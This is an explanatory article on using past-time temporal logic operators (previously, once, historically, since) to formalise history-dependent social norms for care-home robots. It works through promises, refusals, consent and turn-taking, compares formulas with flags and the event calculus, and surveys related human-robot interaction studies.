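# Past-time temporal operators for history-dependent social norms in robots

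## Norms that depend on what has already happened

Past-time temporal operators are symbols in formal logic that turn a statement about the present into one about the past. For example, one operator turns "the resident refuses" into "the resident refused at some point", and another turns it into "the resident refused a moment ago". Philosophers and logicians developed these operators in the 1950s and 1960s to study tense, and computer scientists later adopted them to specify how programs and machines should behave. They also suit robots that live among people, because some social norms apply only because of something that has already happened, such as a promise or a refusal, and a robot needs a precise way to refer to those events in order to follow the norms.

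Suppose a robot in a care home enters a resident's room while the television is on. The resident switches it off to talk, and the robot promises to bring her a glass of water. The robot then proposes a walk in the garden. She refuses, and a moment later she turns the television back on. The robot is still in her room and has to work out what it may do next.

The robot's norms come as obligations, prohibitions and permissions. An obligation requires an action, as when the robot owes the resident her water. A prohibition rules an action out, so after the refusal the robot may not simply propose the same walk again. A permission allows an action without requiring it, so the robot may tidy the table but doesn't have to. People can disagree about details such as how long a refusal should bind, but on any sensible version the robot cannot tell by looking around the room whether the obligation and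 the prohibition apply. A history-dependent norm is one whose applicability cannot be settled from the present moment alone.

To state such norms exactly, a designer first has to fix what counts as the past. The usual choice is to cut the robot's life into steps and to list, for each step, the facts and events that are true at it. A fact, such as the television being on, can last for many steps. An event, such as a promise, happens at a particular step. The logic treats them alike, as names that are either true or false at a given step. The afternoon then looks like this:

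| Step | What happens | Names true at the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot comes in; the television is on | `in_room`, `tv_on` |
| 1 | The resident switches off the set; the robot promises water | `in_room`, `promise_water` |
| 2 | The robot proposes a walk | `in_room`, `propose_walk` |
| 3 | The resident refuses | `in_room`, `refuse_walk` |
| 4 | The television is on again; the robot must choose | `in_room`, `tv_on` |

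A robot's trace is the whole sequence of steps it goes through. The history is the part of the trace from the start up to and including the present step, so it consists of the first three rows at step 2 and all five at step 4. Steps record the order of events but not how long anything took.

Rows 0 and 4 list the same names, but the robot's norms differ because of what happened in steps 1 to 3. At step 0 the robot has no obligations to the resident and may suggest a walk, while at step 4 it must give her water and stop talking about the garden.

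### The four past operators

A formula is a statement built from names like those in the table, and it is true or false at each step. It can use the ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"), as well as past operators, which refer to earlier steps. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give truth conditions equivalent to these, where *i* is the present step and steps are numbered from 0.

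- Previously: `Y p` is true at step *i* exactly when *i* ≥ 1 and `p` is true at step *i* − 1. At step 4 `Y refuse_walk` is true, because the refusal came at step 3.
- Once: `O p` is true at step *i* exactly when `p` is true at some step *k* with 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *i*. `O promise_water` is false at step 0 and true from step 1 onwards.
- Historically: `H p` is true at step *i* exactly when `p` is true at every step *k* with 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *i*. The robot has not left the room, so `H in_room` is true at step 4.
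- Since: `p S q` is true at step *i* exactly when there is a step *k* with 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *i* such that `q` is true at *k*, and `p` is true at every step *j* with *k* < *j* ≤ *i*. At step 4 `tv_on S refuse_walk` is true: the resident refused, and the television has been on at every step after that.

Working these out row by row for the afternoon gives:

| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
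|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Y refuse_walk` | false | false | false | false | true |
| `O promise_water` | false | true | true | true | true |
| `H in_room` | true | true | true | true | true |
| `H tv_on` | true | false | false | false | false |
| `tv_on S refuse_walk` | false | false | false | true | true |
| `tv_on S propose_walk` | false | false | true | false | false |

The operator in the last two rows, `S`, is the one people most easily misread. `tv_on S refuse_walk` is true at step 3, when the resident refused, even though the television was off, because the left-hand formula has to hold only *after* the step at which the right-hand one held. If the right-hand formula is the proposal instead of the refusal, the whole formula is false at step 4, because `tv_on` would have to hold at step 3. The right-hand event must also have occurred, so `tv_on S refuse_walk` is false at step 0, when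 the television is on but nobody has refused anything.

Since also differs from once in that a formula using it can become false again. After `O promise_water` becomes true, it stays true, even when the robot has brought the water and the resident has drunk it. But if the resident switches off her television at step 5, `tv_on S refuse_walk` becomes false and stays false until she refuses another walk. Promises and most refusals come to an end, so people often use since to write norms about them.

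`Y p` is false at step 0 for every `p`, because there is no earlier step. `¬Y p` and `Y ¬p` are therefore different formulas. Suppose a designer wants to let the robot propose a walk unless the resident refused one at the previous step. The condition `¬Y refuse_walk` allows a proposal at step 0, whereas `Y ¬refuse_walk` does not, because it requires an earlier step without a refusal. The formula `¬Y true` is true only at step 0, so it can be used to identify the start of the trace.

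De Giacomo and colleagues take only `Y` and `S` as basic, and define `O p` as `true S p` and `H p` as `¬O ¬p` (there was never a step at which `p` failed). Keeping all four operators makes formulas easier to read.

The operators also nest. One example from De Giacomo and colleagues is close to a norm of everyday life, that a passenger must buy a new ticket before every bus ride:

`H (take_bus → Y (¬take_bus S buy_ticket))`

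The formula means that at every step so far, if there was a ride, then at the step just before it there had been a purchase with no ride since. Suppose the passenger buys a ticket at step 0 and rides at steps 1 and 2. The first ride is allowed because the purchase was at step 0. The second ride requires the inner formula to be true at step 1, but it is false there because the passenger has already ridden since the only purchase. The passenger has therefore travelled on a used ticket. Without the `Y`, the formula would require "no ride since the purchase" at the step of the ride itself, and only a passenger who bought the ticket at that same step could comply.

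A formula like this one, whose only temporal operators are `Y`, `O`, `H` and `S`, is a pure-past formula. De Giacomo and colleagues evaluate such formulas at the last step of a finite trace. This fits a robot in the middle of its day, because its history is a finite trace that ends at the present. Later events cannot change the formula's truth value at that step, but the robot can still get that value wrong if its record of the past is wrong.

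A formula built from past-time operators only states a condition. A norm attaches an obligation, a prohibition or a permission to that condition.

### Operators about the future

Most work on temporal logic uses operators that point the other way. Six of them are common:

- Next: `X p` is true if there is a next step and `p` is true at it.
- Eventually: `F p` is true if `p` is true now or at some later step.
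- Always: `G p` is true if `p` is true now and at every later step.
- Until: `p U q` is true if `q` is true now or at some later step, and `p` is true at every step from now until just before that one.
- Weak until: `p W q` is true if `p U q` is true, or if `p` is true now and at every later step without `q` ever arriving.
- Release: `p R q` is true if `q` is true from now up to and including the first step at which `p` is true, or for good if `p` never becomes true.

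A future-only formula uses only future temporal operators. Several of these mirror a past operator: `X` mirrors `Y`, `F` mirrors `O`, `G` mirrors `H` and `U` mirrors `S`. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate why the direction matters with a robot in a decontaminated room. If the description includes `O get_permit`, the robot obtained its permit at some step so far. If `F` replaces `O`, the robot may still obtain the permit later. A robot that walked in without permission could therefore satisfy the formula with `F` but fail the one with `O`.

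Future and past operators can also appear in the same formula. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, use `G (alarm → O problem)`, which means that at every step from now on, an alarm rings only if there has been some problem. `G` ranges over the future, and `O` refers back from each step that `G` reaches.

### Symbols and origins

Other work uses different symbols for these operators. De Giacomo and colleagues write previously as a circled minus sign and historically as a boxed one. Laroussinie and colleagues add an exponent −1 to the future operators, so X⁻¹ is previously, F⁻¹ is once and G⁻¹ is historically. Philosophers often write P for "it was the case that". The order of the two formulas joined by since can also vary. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* uses S*pq* for "*q* has been true since a time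 when *p* was true", with the starting event first. The formulas below use `Y`, `O`, `H` and `S`, with the starting event on the right of `S`.

The P comes from Arthur Prior, the philosopher who founded modern temporal logic. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) describes how Prior came to it through free will and divine foreknowledge. His wife Mary recalled that he woke her one night in 1953 to tell her that a formalised tense logic was possible. His 1957 book *Time and Modality* has one operator for "sometime in the future" and another for "sometime in the past". Both depend on an implicit "now", which shifts with the moment of evaluation. In the care home, "now" is the robot's present step.

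Hans Kamp added the operators since and until to temporal logic in his 1968 doctoral dissertation. He proved that with these two operators, temporal logic can express everything that first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "every" and "some", can express about which names are true at which points of an ordered sequence. Vardi notes that operators that apply to a single formula, such as once and historically, are not enough for this. The operator since therefore cannot be defined by combining the others.

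Prior's and Kamp's operators exclude the present moment. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) also defines them this way, calling them "strict" and contrasting them with the inclusive versions that computer scientists usually prefer. At step 3, while the resident is refusing, `O refuse_walk` is already true, but the corresponding formula with Prior's P is false until step 4. Prior's "it was the case that `p`" can be written in the notation used here as `Y O p`, and Kamp's since as `Y (p S q)`. A robot whose designer has mixed up the two conventions will react to a refusal one step late.

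Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic from philosophy to computing by proposing it as a way to reason about programs. He built the richer of his two systems by modifying an existing tense logic. Vardi calls the paper the "big bang" of the field. The logic that grew out of it had only future operators. Programmers could usually do without past operators because they usually want to specify a whole run from its first step, which has no past. For formulas evaluated at that step, future operators alone have the full expressive power of first-order logic.

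Pnueli returned to past operators in 1985 with "The Glory of the Past", written with Orna Lichtenstein and Lenore Zuck. De Giacomo and colleagues credit the three with observing that some specifications are easier and more natural to state when they can refer to earlier events. Reynolds continued the argument for past operators in computer science in *More Past Glories* (2000). The argument rests more on convenience than on expressive power. Laroussinie and colleagues accept that past operators make specifications more natural, but add that verification algorithms become harder to implement. By 2020, De Giacomo and colleagues could cite several proposals to use past-time logic for norms in systems of many interacting agents, a setting similar to that of a robot among the residents and staff of a care home.

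That robot still has to act at step 4. Its designer could have avoided the past operators by having the robot store a true-or-false value when the resident refuses, or by writing each norm as a requirement on the future from step 0 onwards. What do `Y`, `O`, `H` and `S` offer that these methods don't? The trace may also have thousands of steps by the evening. How much of it does the robot have to remember to know which of its norms apply at each new step?

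## Writing promises, refusals and turns as formulas

Comparing past operators with stored values and future-only formulas requires some norms written out exactly. The promised water and the refused walk from the care home show most of the difficulties. For each, the designer writes a formula for a condition, such as "the promise is open", and then uses it in a larger formula that rules something out at every step.

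### Promises

Four events describe a promise. `promised` is true at the step at which the robot makes the promise, and at no other. `kept` is true when the robot delivers the water, `released` when the resident tells the robot not to bother, and `due` when the deadline arrives. With `∨` for "or", the condition is

`¬(kept ∨ released) S promised`

This formula is true if the robot has made the promise and has not delivered on it or been released from it since. The promise is open while the formula is true.

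An open promise is not yet a broken one. The robot breaks it only if the deadline arrives while it is open, so the norm is

`G (due → ¬(¬(kept ∨ released) S promised))`

If the robot hands over the water at the step when it is due, it complies, because `kept` makes the since formula false at that step. A promise without a deadline never leads to a breach under this norm, however long the robot delays.

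The promise also stays open after a breach, so the robot still owes the water, only late. That suits water but not a wake-up call for seven o'clock, which is no use at nine. A designer might try to close such promises by adding `due` to the events on the left, as in `¬(kept ∨ released ∨ due) S promised`. But that formula becomes false at exactly the step at which the deadline arrives, so the norm would never detect a breach. The condition for a breach has to look one step back instead:

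`due ∧ ¬(kept ∨ released) ∧ Y (¬(kept ∨ released ∨ due) S promised)`

This is true if the promise was open one step ago, the deadline has now come, and there has been no delivery or release at the last moment.

### Refusals

For the walk, let `ask` be true when the robot proposes it, `refuse` when the resident says no, and `reopen` when she brings the subject up again herself. The strictest norm is

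`G (ask → ¬Y O refuse)`

The robot may ask only if there was no refusal before the present step, so a single refusal stops it from asking for the rest of the trace. That may be right for a resident who has refused to let the robot photograph her. For a walk it is too harsh, since she may feel like one tomorrow. If `S` replaces `O`, an event can end the refusal:

`G (ask → ¬Y (¬reopen S refuse))`

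The inner formula is true when the resident has refused and has not reopened the subject since. The designer has to decide, for each kind of request, whether a "no" is final, because logic can't determine which of the two norms is better.

### Checking a trace

The trace below has eight steps, with at most one event in each. The last three columns show whether the promise is open, whether a refusal stands, and whether a refusal stood one step earlier.

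| Step | Event | `¬(kept ∨ released) S promised` | `¬reopen S refuse` | `Y (¬reopen S refuse)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `promised` | true | false | false |
| 1 | `ask` | true | false | false |
| 2 | `refuse` | true | true | false |
| 3 | none | true | true | true |
| 4 | `reopen` | true | false | true |
| 5 | `ask` | true | false | false |
| 6 | `kept` | false | false | false |
| 7 | `due` | false | false | false |

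The refusal norm matters only at steps 1 and 5, where the robot asks. The last column is false at both, so the robot complies. The promise norm matters only at step 7, when the water is due, and by then the promise is no longer open, so the robot complies with that norm too. But under the stricter norm with `O`, the question at step 5 would be a violation, because the resident refused at step 2 and nothing she does later can change that.

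Suppose the robot also asks at step 3. The last column is true at that step, so the robot violates the refusal norm. The resident's change of mind doesn't excuse the question, because it comes later, at step 4. The promise norm is unaffected.

If the robot instead never brings the water, step 6 is empty and the promise is still open at step 7. The robot breaks the promise when the deadline arrives. In both variants, the verdict comes at a definite step, and anyone with the trace can check it by filling in the columns.

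### Events that share a step

In the trace above, each event has its own step. In practice, a designer may use one step per exchange of words, which puts a question and its answer in the same row. The `Y` in the refusal norm then becomes important.

Suppose the robot proposes the walk for the first time and the resident refuses in the same step. The robot complies with the norm that includes `Y`, because no refusal was in force one step earlier. If `Y` is dropped, the norm becomes `G (ask → ¬(¬reopen S refuse))`, and the robot violates it by asking the question she refused, so it would have to know her answer before asking in order to comply.

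Omitting `Y` is sometimes right, though. Suppose the resident refused an hour ago and now says, "What about that walk?", and the robot replies, "Shall we go now?" If both remarks fall into one step, the formula without `Y` gives the correct verdict and the formula with it does not.

| Events in one step | Norm with `Y` | Norm without `Y` |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks for the first time and the resident refuses | complies | violates |
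| After an earlier refusal, the resident reopens the subject and the robot asks | violates | complies |

A longer formula gives the sensible verdict in both rows:

`G (ask → (reopen ∨ ¬Y (¬reopen S refuse)))`

If the robot pesters the resident and she gives in within the same step, the robot counts as complying with the norm, because the row lists `ask` and `reopen` without their order. No formula over these names can distinguish this case from the polite one, where the resident reopens the matter before the robot asks. The designer has to shorten the steps or use different names for a reopening that the resident started and one that she was talked into.

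Promises have a similar problem. If `promised` and `kept` are both true at step 0, the promise counts as open from then on, because the left-hand side of `since` doesn't apply at the starting step. This is right if the robot delivers one glass of water and promises another while putting the first one down, but wrong if it promises a glass and hands it over straight away.

### Two promises under one name

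Suppose the resident asks for a glass of water at step 0 and another for her visitor at step 1, and the robot promises both. At step 2 it brings only the resident's glass. `¬(kept ∨ released) S promised` is now false, so according to the formula the robot owes nothing, even though it hasn't brought the visitor's glass. The formula depends only on whether a delivery or release followed the latest promise, not on how many promises the robot made.

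Giving each promise its own name solves this in small cases, and a later section covers separate records for each person and promise. Obligations raise a similar problem. *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (Ghari, 2021) combines past and future operators with obligations that each carry a reason. In one of its examples, a man must meet Mary because he promised her he would, and must not meet her because he promised his wife he wouldn't. Standard logics of obligation leave out the reasons, so the two obligations contradict each other. Attaching a reason to each lets the logic represent both and shows which promise the man will break if he goes. A robot that has promised the resident coffee and promised the nurse not to serve the resident any is in the same position.

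### Consent, turns and reports

A refusal norm allows an action until someone says no. For other actions the default is the opposite. A robot that helps the resident out of her chair should not touch her arm until she has said yes, and it should stop if she changes her mind. With `consent` for the yes and `withdraw` for the change of mind, the norm is

`G (touch → (¬withdraw ∧ Y (¬withdraw S consent)))`

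The part after `Y` means that by the previous step she had consented and had not since withdrawn her consent. The extra `¬withdraw` covers the present step, so she can still stop the robot as it reaches for her.

A since formula fits one of the requirements that Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, take from the philosophy of consent. On their account, only an act can change or revoke consent, regardless of how much time passes. In their example, a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep. The parent is no longer doing anything to consent, but the consent still holds.

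Withdrawal is only one way for a consent to end. Apeiron and colleagues describe a life cycle with seven states, starting with negotiation. An active consent can end because it expires unused, someone withdraws, the parties do everything they agreed to, or one of them violates the terms. In the notation used here, a consent is active while `¬(expire ∨ withdraw ∨ fulfil ∨ violate) S agree` is true. If `fulfil` were left out, a diner who let a robot waiter take her soup bowl would also have agreed to let it take her main course. Including it limits each consent to one plate, just as each ticket in the earlier bus example was good for one ride.

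Turn-taking also needs since. Suppose the robot plays draughts with the resident and must not move twice in a row:

`G (robot_turn → ¬Y (¬person_turn S robot_turn))`

Under the first norm, the robot may move unless it has already moved and the person has not moved since. A similar formula, `G (robot_turn → Y (¬robot_turn S person_turn))`, lets the robot move only if the person has moved and the robot has not moved since. Only the first norm lets the robot open the game.

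Another norm of this kind comes from search and rescue. van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, consider robots that search a building together and must tell the others that they have surveyed a room before they go to the next one. If `survey` is true at the step at which a robot finishes a room, a past version is

`G (leave → ¬Y (¬report S survey))`

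The robot may not leave while it still has a report to make. van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the norm with future operators instead, and define "before" using until. They explain that simply giving the robot the goal of informing the others does not guarantee that it will do so in time. Adding a rule that a robot with a surveyed room should report it is not enough either, because that rule competes with the existing rule for moving on, and the robot may well leave first. To make the norm executable, they translate it into rules with an extra atom, read as "waiting", which carries the unfinished duty from one step to the next. The formula `¬report S survey` expresses much the same thing.

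### Deciding what counts

All these formulas use names like `refuse` without defining them. Someone still has to decide which words and gestures make a name true, and that decision is much of the difficulty of a social norm.

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, treat this question for robots in the most detail. Their argument rests on tort law and worked examples, not an experiment. They distinguish cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it, or attach a condition to it. In one example, a waiter is about to refill a glass, and the guest holds a palm over it and says "not yet". If a robot recorded this as `refuse`, it would not offer her wine again until she asked. If it recorded nothing, it might return within a minute. The guest expects it to return later, so the designer needs a separate event and a rule for when it stops applying,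 for instance `¬glass_empty S not_yet`, which holds from the "not yet" until the glass is empty.

Sarathy and colleagues also point out that a plain "no" can be either a denial or a revocation, depending on whether the person had agreed before. The meaning of the word therefore depends on the history too, and a past formula can express it. If the guest says `no`, she revokes an earlier consent exactly when

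`no ∧ Y (¬no S consent)`

is true. A condition such as "only if it is a 1991 Malbec" is easier, because it concerns the bottle in the robot's hand. The designer can record the consent as `consent_malbec` and require both that it still stands and that `malbec` is true now.

People also consent and refuse without words. Diners lean back from the table or lay their knife and fork a certain way to show that they have finished, and pick up a fork to show that they haven't. In the legal tradition that Sarathy and colleagues draw on, actual consent is a state of mind and such signs are only evidence of it, whereas Apeiron and colleagues require an act. The second view is more workable for a trace, since a robot can record a gesture but not a willingness. It still needs limits because, under the law, some people lack the capacity to consent. A care-home robot might have to leave `consent` false when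 a resident with severe dementia says yes.

Touching someone can also be acceptable even if she has never consented. Sarathy and colleagues discuss a passer-by who pushes a child out of the way of a car, where the law presumes that the child would have agreed. The consent norm above forbids the push. To allow it, the designer has to add an exception, such as `emergency`, to the right-hand side of the arrow.

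It is harder still to decide whether two requests are the same. If the resident refuses a walk in the garden, may the robot propose a walk to the shops? Apeiron and colleagues tie each consent to a particular agent, action, goal and set of norms, and treat a change in any of these as a new consent. This is a good way to stop a robot from applying a consent too broadly, but the same rule applied to refusals would let the robot escape any refusal by changing a detail, such as proposing the same walk at four o'clock instead of three. A cautious designer would therefore use narrow names for consent and broad names for refusals. Even for consent, how narrow the names should be is an open question. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, asks where one consent ends and another begins, with the example of a person who lets her software agent invite others to meetings and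 then finds that someone she didn't want has received an invitation.

People can at least sort requests with some consistency. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 80 participants looked at pictures of places such as a library or a beach and typed what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. Two research assistants then decided which answers expressed the same norm, such as "read", "read a book" and "read books", and their agreement was above 80%. Proposals to a resident differ from these answers, and her view of what she refused matters more than that of two assistants. But the result suggests that designers could draw up the categories by asking people, and should expect some disagreement.

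The least settled of these questions is what counts as a reopening. A request from the resident surely does, but a sunny afternoon or a cheerful mood is more doubtful. Apeiron and colleagues hold that someone who gave consent through an act can change it only through another act, so that both sides know about the change. If the same holds for refusals, the robot has to wait for the resident to say or do something, and may not infer from her mood that she would now agree. A designer who finds this too strict can let other events end a refusal, such as the start of a new day in `¬(reopen ∨ new_day) S refuse`, but the resident should then know that her refusal lasts only until morning.

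### Experiments with broken promises

Experiments in human-robot interaction show that people hold robots to their promises. In *I Don’t Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot break a promise to a person during a competitive game. In a two-by-two design with 82 participants, the robot presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied what it had done. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot framed the breach as a matter of integrity and then denied it.

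Other researchers have studied promises as a way to repair trust. World Economic Forum (2023) describes a University of Michigan experiment with 240 participants, in which a robot made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concluded that trust cannot be fully restored after three violations and repairs. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) similarly reports that, in work with a simulated warehouse robot, no strategy fully repaired people's view of the robot's ability or integrity after three violations. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects over repeated interactions, and denials consistently did worst. Participants also saw a human-like robot that made promises as less benevolent than a machine-like robot that made the same ones.

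In the warehouse experiments, participants' trust did not fully recover after an apology. This is a reason not to let an apology clear the robot's record of a breach, as a condition such as `¬apologise S breach` would. The promises in these experiments also differ from the promise of water. No single act keeps the promise "I will do better next time", and the robot breaks it with its next mistake. Its norm is `G (mistake → ¬Y O promised)`, which has the same form as the norm for a permanent refusal.

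*Robot Broken Promise?*, by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, reports another online experiment, in which a robot's words and gestures repeatedly failed to match. The mismatch significantly lowered participants' trust overall. The experiment compared repairs that added features such as warnings and promises to an apology, and some participants saw the robot break the promise it had just made. None of these experiments had a robot repeat a refused request, so they don't help a designer choose between `O` and `S` in the refusal norm or decide how long a refusal should last.

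### From English to formulas

A resident will say "don't ask me again unless I bring it up", and either a designer or a program has to translate that into a formula such as `¬reopen S refuse`. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) measured how well current programs do this, counting a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

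Schön and colleagues used three sets of written English instructions. One has 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects. Another has 1,992 sentences whose formulas have shapes absent from the training data. The third has 599 commands for a rover in a mine, paraphrased by a language model. They also built a translator that is small enough to run on a robot and chooses among fixed options instead of generating text.

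| Translator | Places and objects | Unseen shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (cloud) | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (cloud) | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

None of the 20 local language models tested without fine-tuning exceeded 57.5% on any set. The high scores for the mine rover come from commands that combine eleven known families of patterns. The middle column is a better guide to social norms, which often nest one temporal condition inside another. Even the strongest models got about a quarter of the formulas in that column wrong. Most of the instructions are tasks, such as fetching a charge or avoiding a car park. A few resemble norms, such as the rule that the rover must hold still whenever a person is near, but that rule depends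 only on the present. Schön and colleagues note that human-written instructions are scarce.

This work uses no past operators. Its formulas use next, until and operators definable from them. Schön and colleagues list nine general patterns, drawn from two older catalogues, and all nine use only future operators. One of the older catalogues, by Menghi and colleagues, contains a pattern called "past avoidance", but it too is written as an until formula, which says that one thing is avoided until another has happened.

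With these patterns, a translator could render the resident's request as `G (refuse → (¬ask U reopen))`. This formula obliges the robot to stay silent, but it also requires the resident to bring up the walk some day. If she never does, the trace violates the formula even though the robot did what she wanted. Weak until, `W`, removes the extra requirement. Schön and colleagues mention that their own list uses strong until, while the corresponding pattern in the catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues uses weak until.

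## What past operators add to rules about the present

Formulas such as `¬reopen S refuse` take care to write, and a designer may prefer a plain list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, then that action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted". In a static rule base, every condition concerns only the present step. Such rules are easy to read and quick to check, and researchers still use them. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have a simulated shopper learn rules of this kind by watching others in a supermarket. In a given state, the learner treats an action as obligatory if everyone it watched took only that action, permitted if they took it among others, and forbidden if it never saw anyone take it.

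For the task of walking to the shopping baskets, the state is only the shopper's position on the floor. The learner found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions it had to consider, and it completed the task nearly every time from the start of its training. Position is enough here because the right way to the baskets doesn't depend on what the shopper did earlier. But whether she may leave the store depends on whether she has already paid for her food. The supermarket simulation has separate monitors for violations such as shoplifting, and Scheutz and Little note that these monitors can track norms written in temporal logic.

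### Two histories with the same present

Suppose the robot in the care home spends two afternoons with the resident. She refuses a walk on one afternoon. On the other, she says she'll think about it, which the robot doesn't record as a refusal.

| Step | Afternoon with a refusal | Afternoon without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `in_room`, `tv_on` | `in_room`, `tv_on` |
| 1 | `in_room`, `ask` | `in_room`, `ask` |
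| 2 | `in_room`, `refuse` | `in_room` |
| 3 | `in_room`, `tv_on` | `in_room`, `tv_on` |

A static rule base takes the set of names true at the present step and gives a verdict on each action. At step 3 that set is the same on both afternoons, so the verdict on `ask` must be the same too. But the refusal norm, `G (ask → ¬Y (¬reopen S refuse))`, forbids `ask` only on the afternoon with the refusal, so either verdict is wrong on one of the afternoons. Adding rules, exceptions or priorities can't help, because they all use the same set. The same is true of every history-dependent norm, since each has two histories that end with the same set of true names but require different verdicts.

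Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, prove a similar result about taking turns. In their simplest case, one producer makes one item at a time and two consumers want it. When both requests are waiting, a static system of norms can either forbid the producer to serve one of the consumers or forbid nothing. If it forbids serving one, that consumer is never served in that state, because a static system always imposes the same prohibition in the same state. If it forbids nothing, the producer may favour one consumer forever.

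The care home has the same problem if two residents keep calling the robot at the same moment. A past formula can settle whose turn it is:

`G ((call_a ∧ call_b ∧ help_a) → ¬Y (¬help_b S help_a))`

When both residents call, the robot may not help resident A if she was the last one it helped. A second formula puts the same restriction on helping resident B, which protects A.

Huang and colleagues add a "normative state" to the state of the world instead of using past operators. A function updates the normative state at every step. This state might be the number of the consumer whose turn has come, or a queue of waiting requests. They prove that with either of these, every request eventually succeeds.

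### Adding a flag

The same remedy works for the refused walk. In the proof, nothing in the row for step 3 reflects the refusal, but a designer can change that by having the robot set a flag, `refused`, when the resident says no. The rows then differ, and the static rule "if `refused`, then `ask` is forbidden" gives the right verdict on both afternoons. A finite set of flags can replace any pure-past formula, and a program can update those flags automatically. Any norm a robot can follow with past operators, it can therefore also follow with well-chosen flags. Past operators still matter because someone has to choose the flags and can easily choose badly.

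Researchers have developed systematic ways to define flags. One of the oldest is the event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It works with fluents, which are facts that can change over time. In the version in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), a designer would write two rules for the refusal:

- `initiates(refuse, T, refused)`: a refusal starts the fluent `refused`.
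- `terminates(reopen, T, refused)`: a reopening ends it.

General axioms do the rest. The fluent holds at a time T2 if an event that initiates it happened at some earlier time T1, and no event that terminates it happened from T1 up to just before T2. Nobody has to write a rule to carry the refusal through the steps in which nothing relevant happens. In past operators, the condition for `refused` is

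`Y (¬reopen S (refuse ∧ ¬reopen))`

This is almost the condition in the refusal norm. The `Y` comes from the requirement that T1 be earlier than T2. The two conditions differ only when the resident refuses and reopens the matter in the same step. In that case, the refusal stands under the refusal norm but has no effect under the event calculus.

A fluent can also stand for the norm itself. In *Normative design using inductive learning* (2011), permissions and obligations are "normative fluents" that events start and end. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives each obligation an aim and a deadline, so the promise of water could become an obligation to deliver a glass before dinner. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) treats the obligations between parties to a contract as fluents that are all false at the start and change only when someone acts.

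*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) represents normative fluents in answer-set programming. In this method, a designer writes rules, and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy the rules and include only facts supported by a rule. The paper's example program plans the response to an earthquake. If it detects poison in the water, it must stop distribution within two time units. This obligation starts when the detection is complete and ends when the program complies or the deadline passes. One general rule carries every fluent forward until another rule terminates it.

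Each obligation also records the state in which it began, so two detections create two obligations. But a single action can discharge both, because the rule for compliance only requires that the action take place while the obligation is in force. If a robot promised one glass of water to the resident and another to her visitor, one delivery would discharge both promises. The designer would need a different action for each glass.

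### When nobody clears the flag

Suppose a programmer writes the line that sets `refused` when the resident says no, and forgets the line that clears it when she brings the walk up again. The flag in this table has the value it had at the start of each step:

| Step | Event | Flag `refused` | `Y (¬reopen S refuse)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `ask` | false | false |
| 1 | `refuse` | false | false |
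| 2 | none | true | true |
| 3 | `reopen` | true | true |
| 4 | `ask` | true | false |

At step 4 the resident has just mentioned the garden, but the rule base still forbids the robot to suggest going there. The flag acts like the condition `Y O refuse`, which makes a temporary refusal permanent. A designer who works with formulas can make the same mistake by writing `O` instead of `S`, but a reviewer can see from the norm that no event ends the refusal. With the flag, the rule looks correct because the fault is a missing line elsewhere in the program.

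A designer can just as easily clear a flag too early. In Shams and colleagues' program, a prohibition terminates as soon as the agent violates it. If a designer used the same rule for refusals, a robot that asked the resident again after she refused could keep asking until she refused again. The equivalent formula, `¬(reopen ∨ ask) S refuse`, has the same error, but the `ask` is easy to see.

Flags become harder to manage when one condition contains another. The bus norm, `H (take_bus → Y (¬take_bus S buy_ticket))`, needs two flags. Buying a ticket sets `has_ticket` and riding clears it, while `always_paid` starts true and becomes permanently false if someone rides without a ticket. The program must check `has_ticket` before the ride clears it, or it will count every ride as unpaid. The formula specifies this order with `Y`, which evaluates the ticket condition at the step before the ride.

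New norms can also interfere with old flags. Suppose the robot starts a new trace each morning, and the care home now wants it to tell the night nurse about every walk the resident refused that day. A programmer might reuse the `refused` flag. If nothing clears the flag, the report is correct, but the robot won't discuss the garden even after the resident reopens the subject. If the programmer fixes this by clearing the flag when the resident reopens the subject, the report omits refusals that the resident later took back. The two norms need separate flags because the report depends on `O refuse`, while the robot's avoidance of the subject depends on `¬reopen S refuse`. Formulas can't interfere in this way, because evaluating one doesn't change anything another depends on.

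A designer can keep the flag and use a formula to test it. With `↔` for "exactly when", the test is

`G (refused ↔ Y (¬reopen S refuse))`

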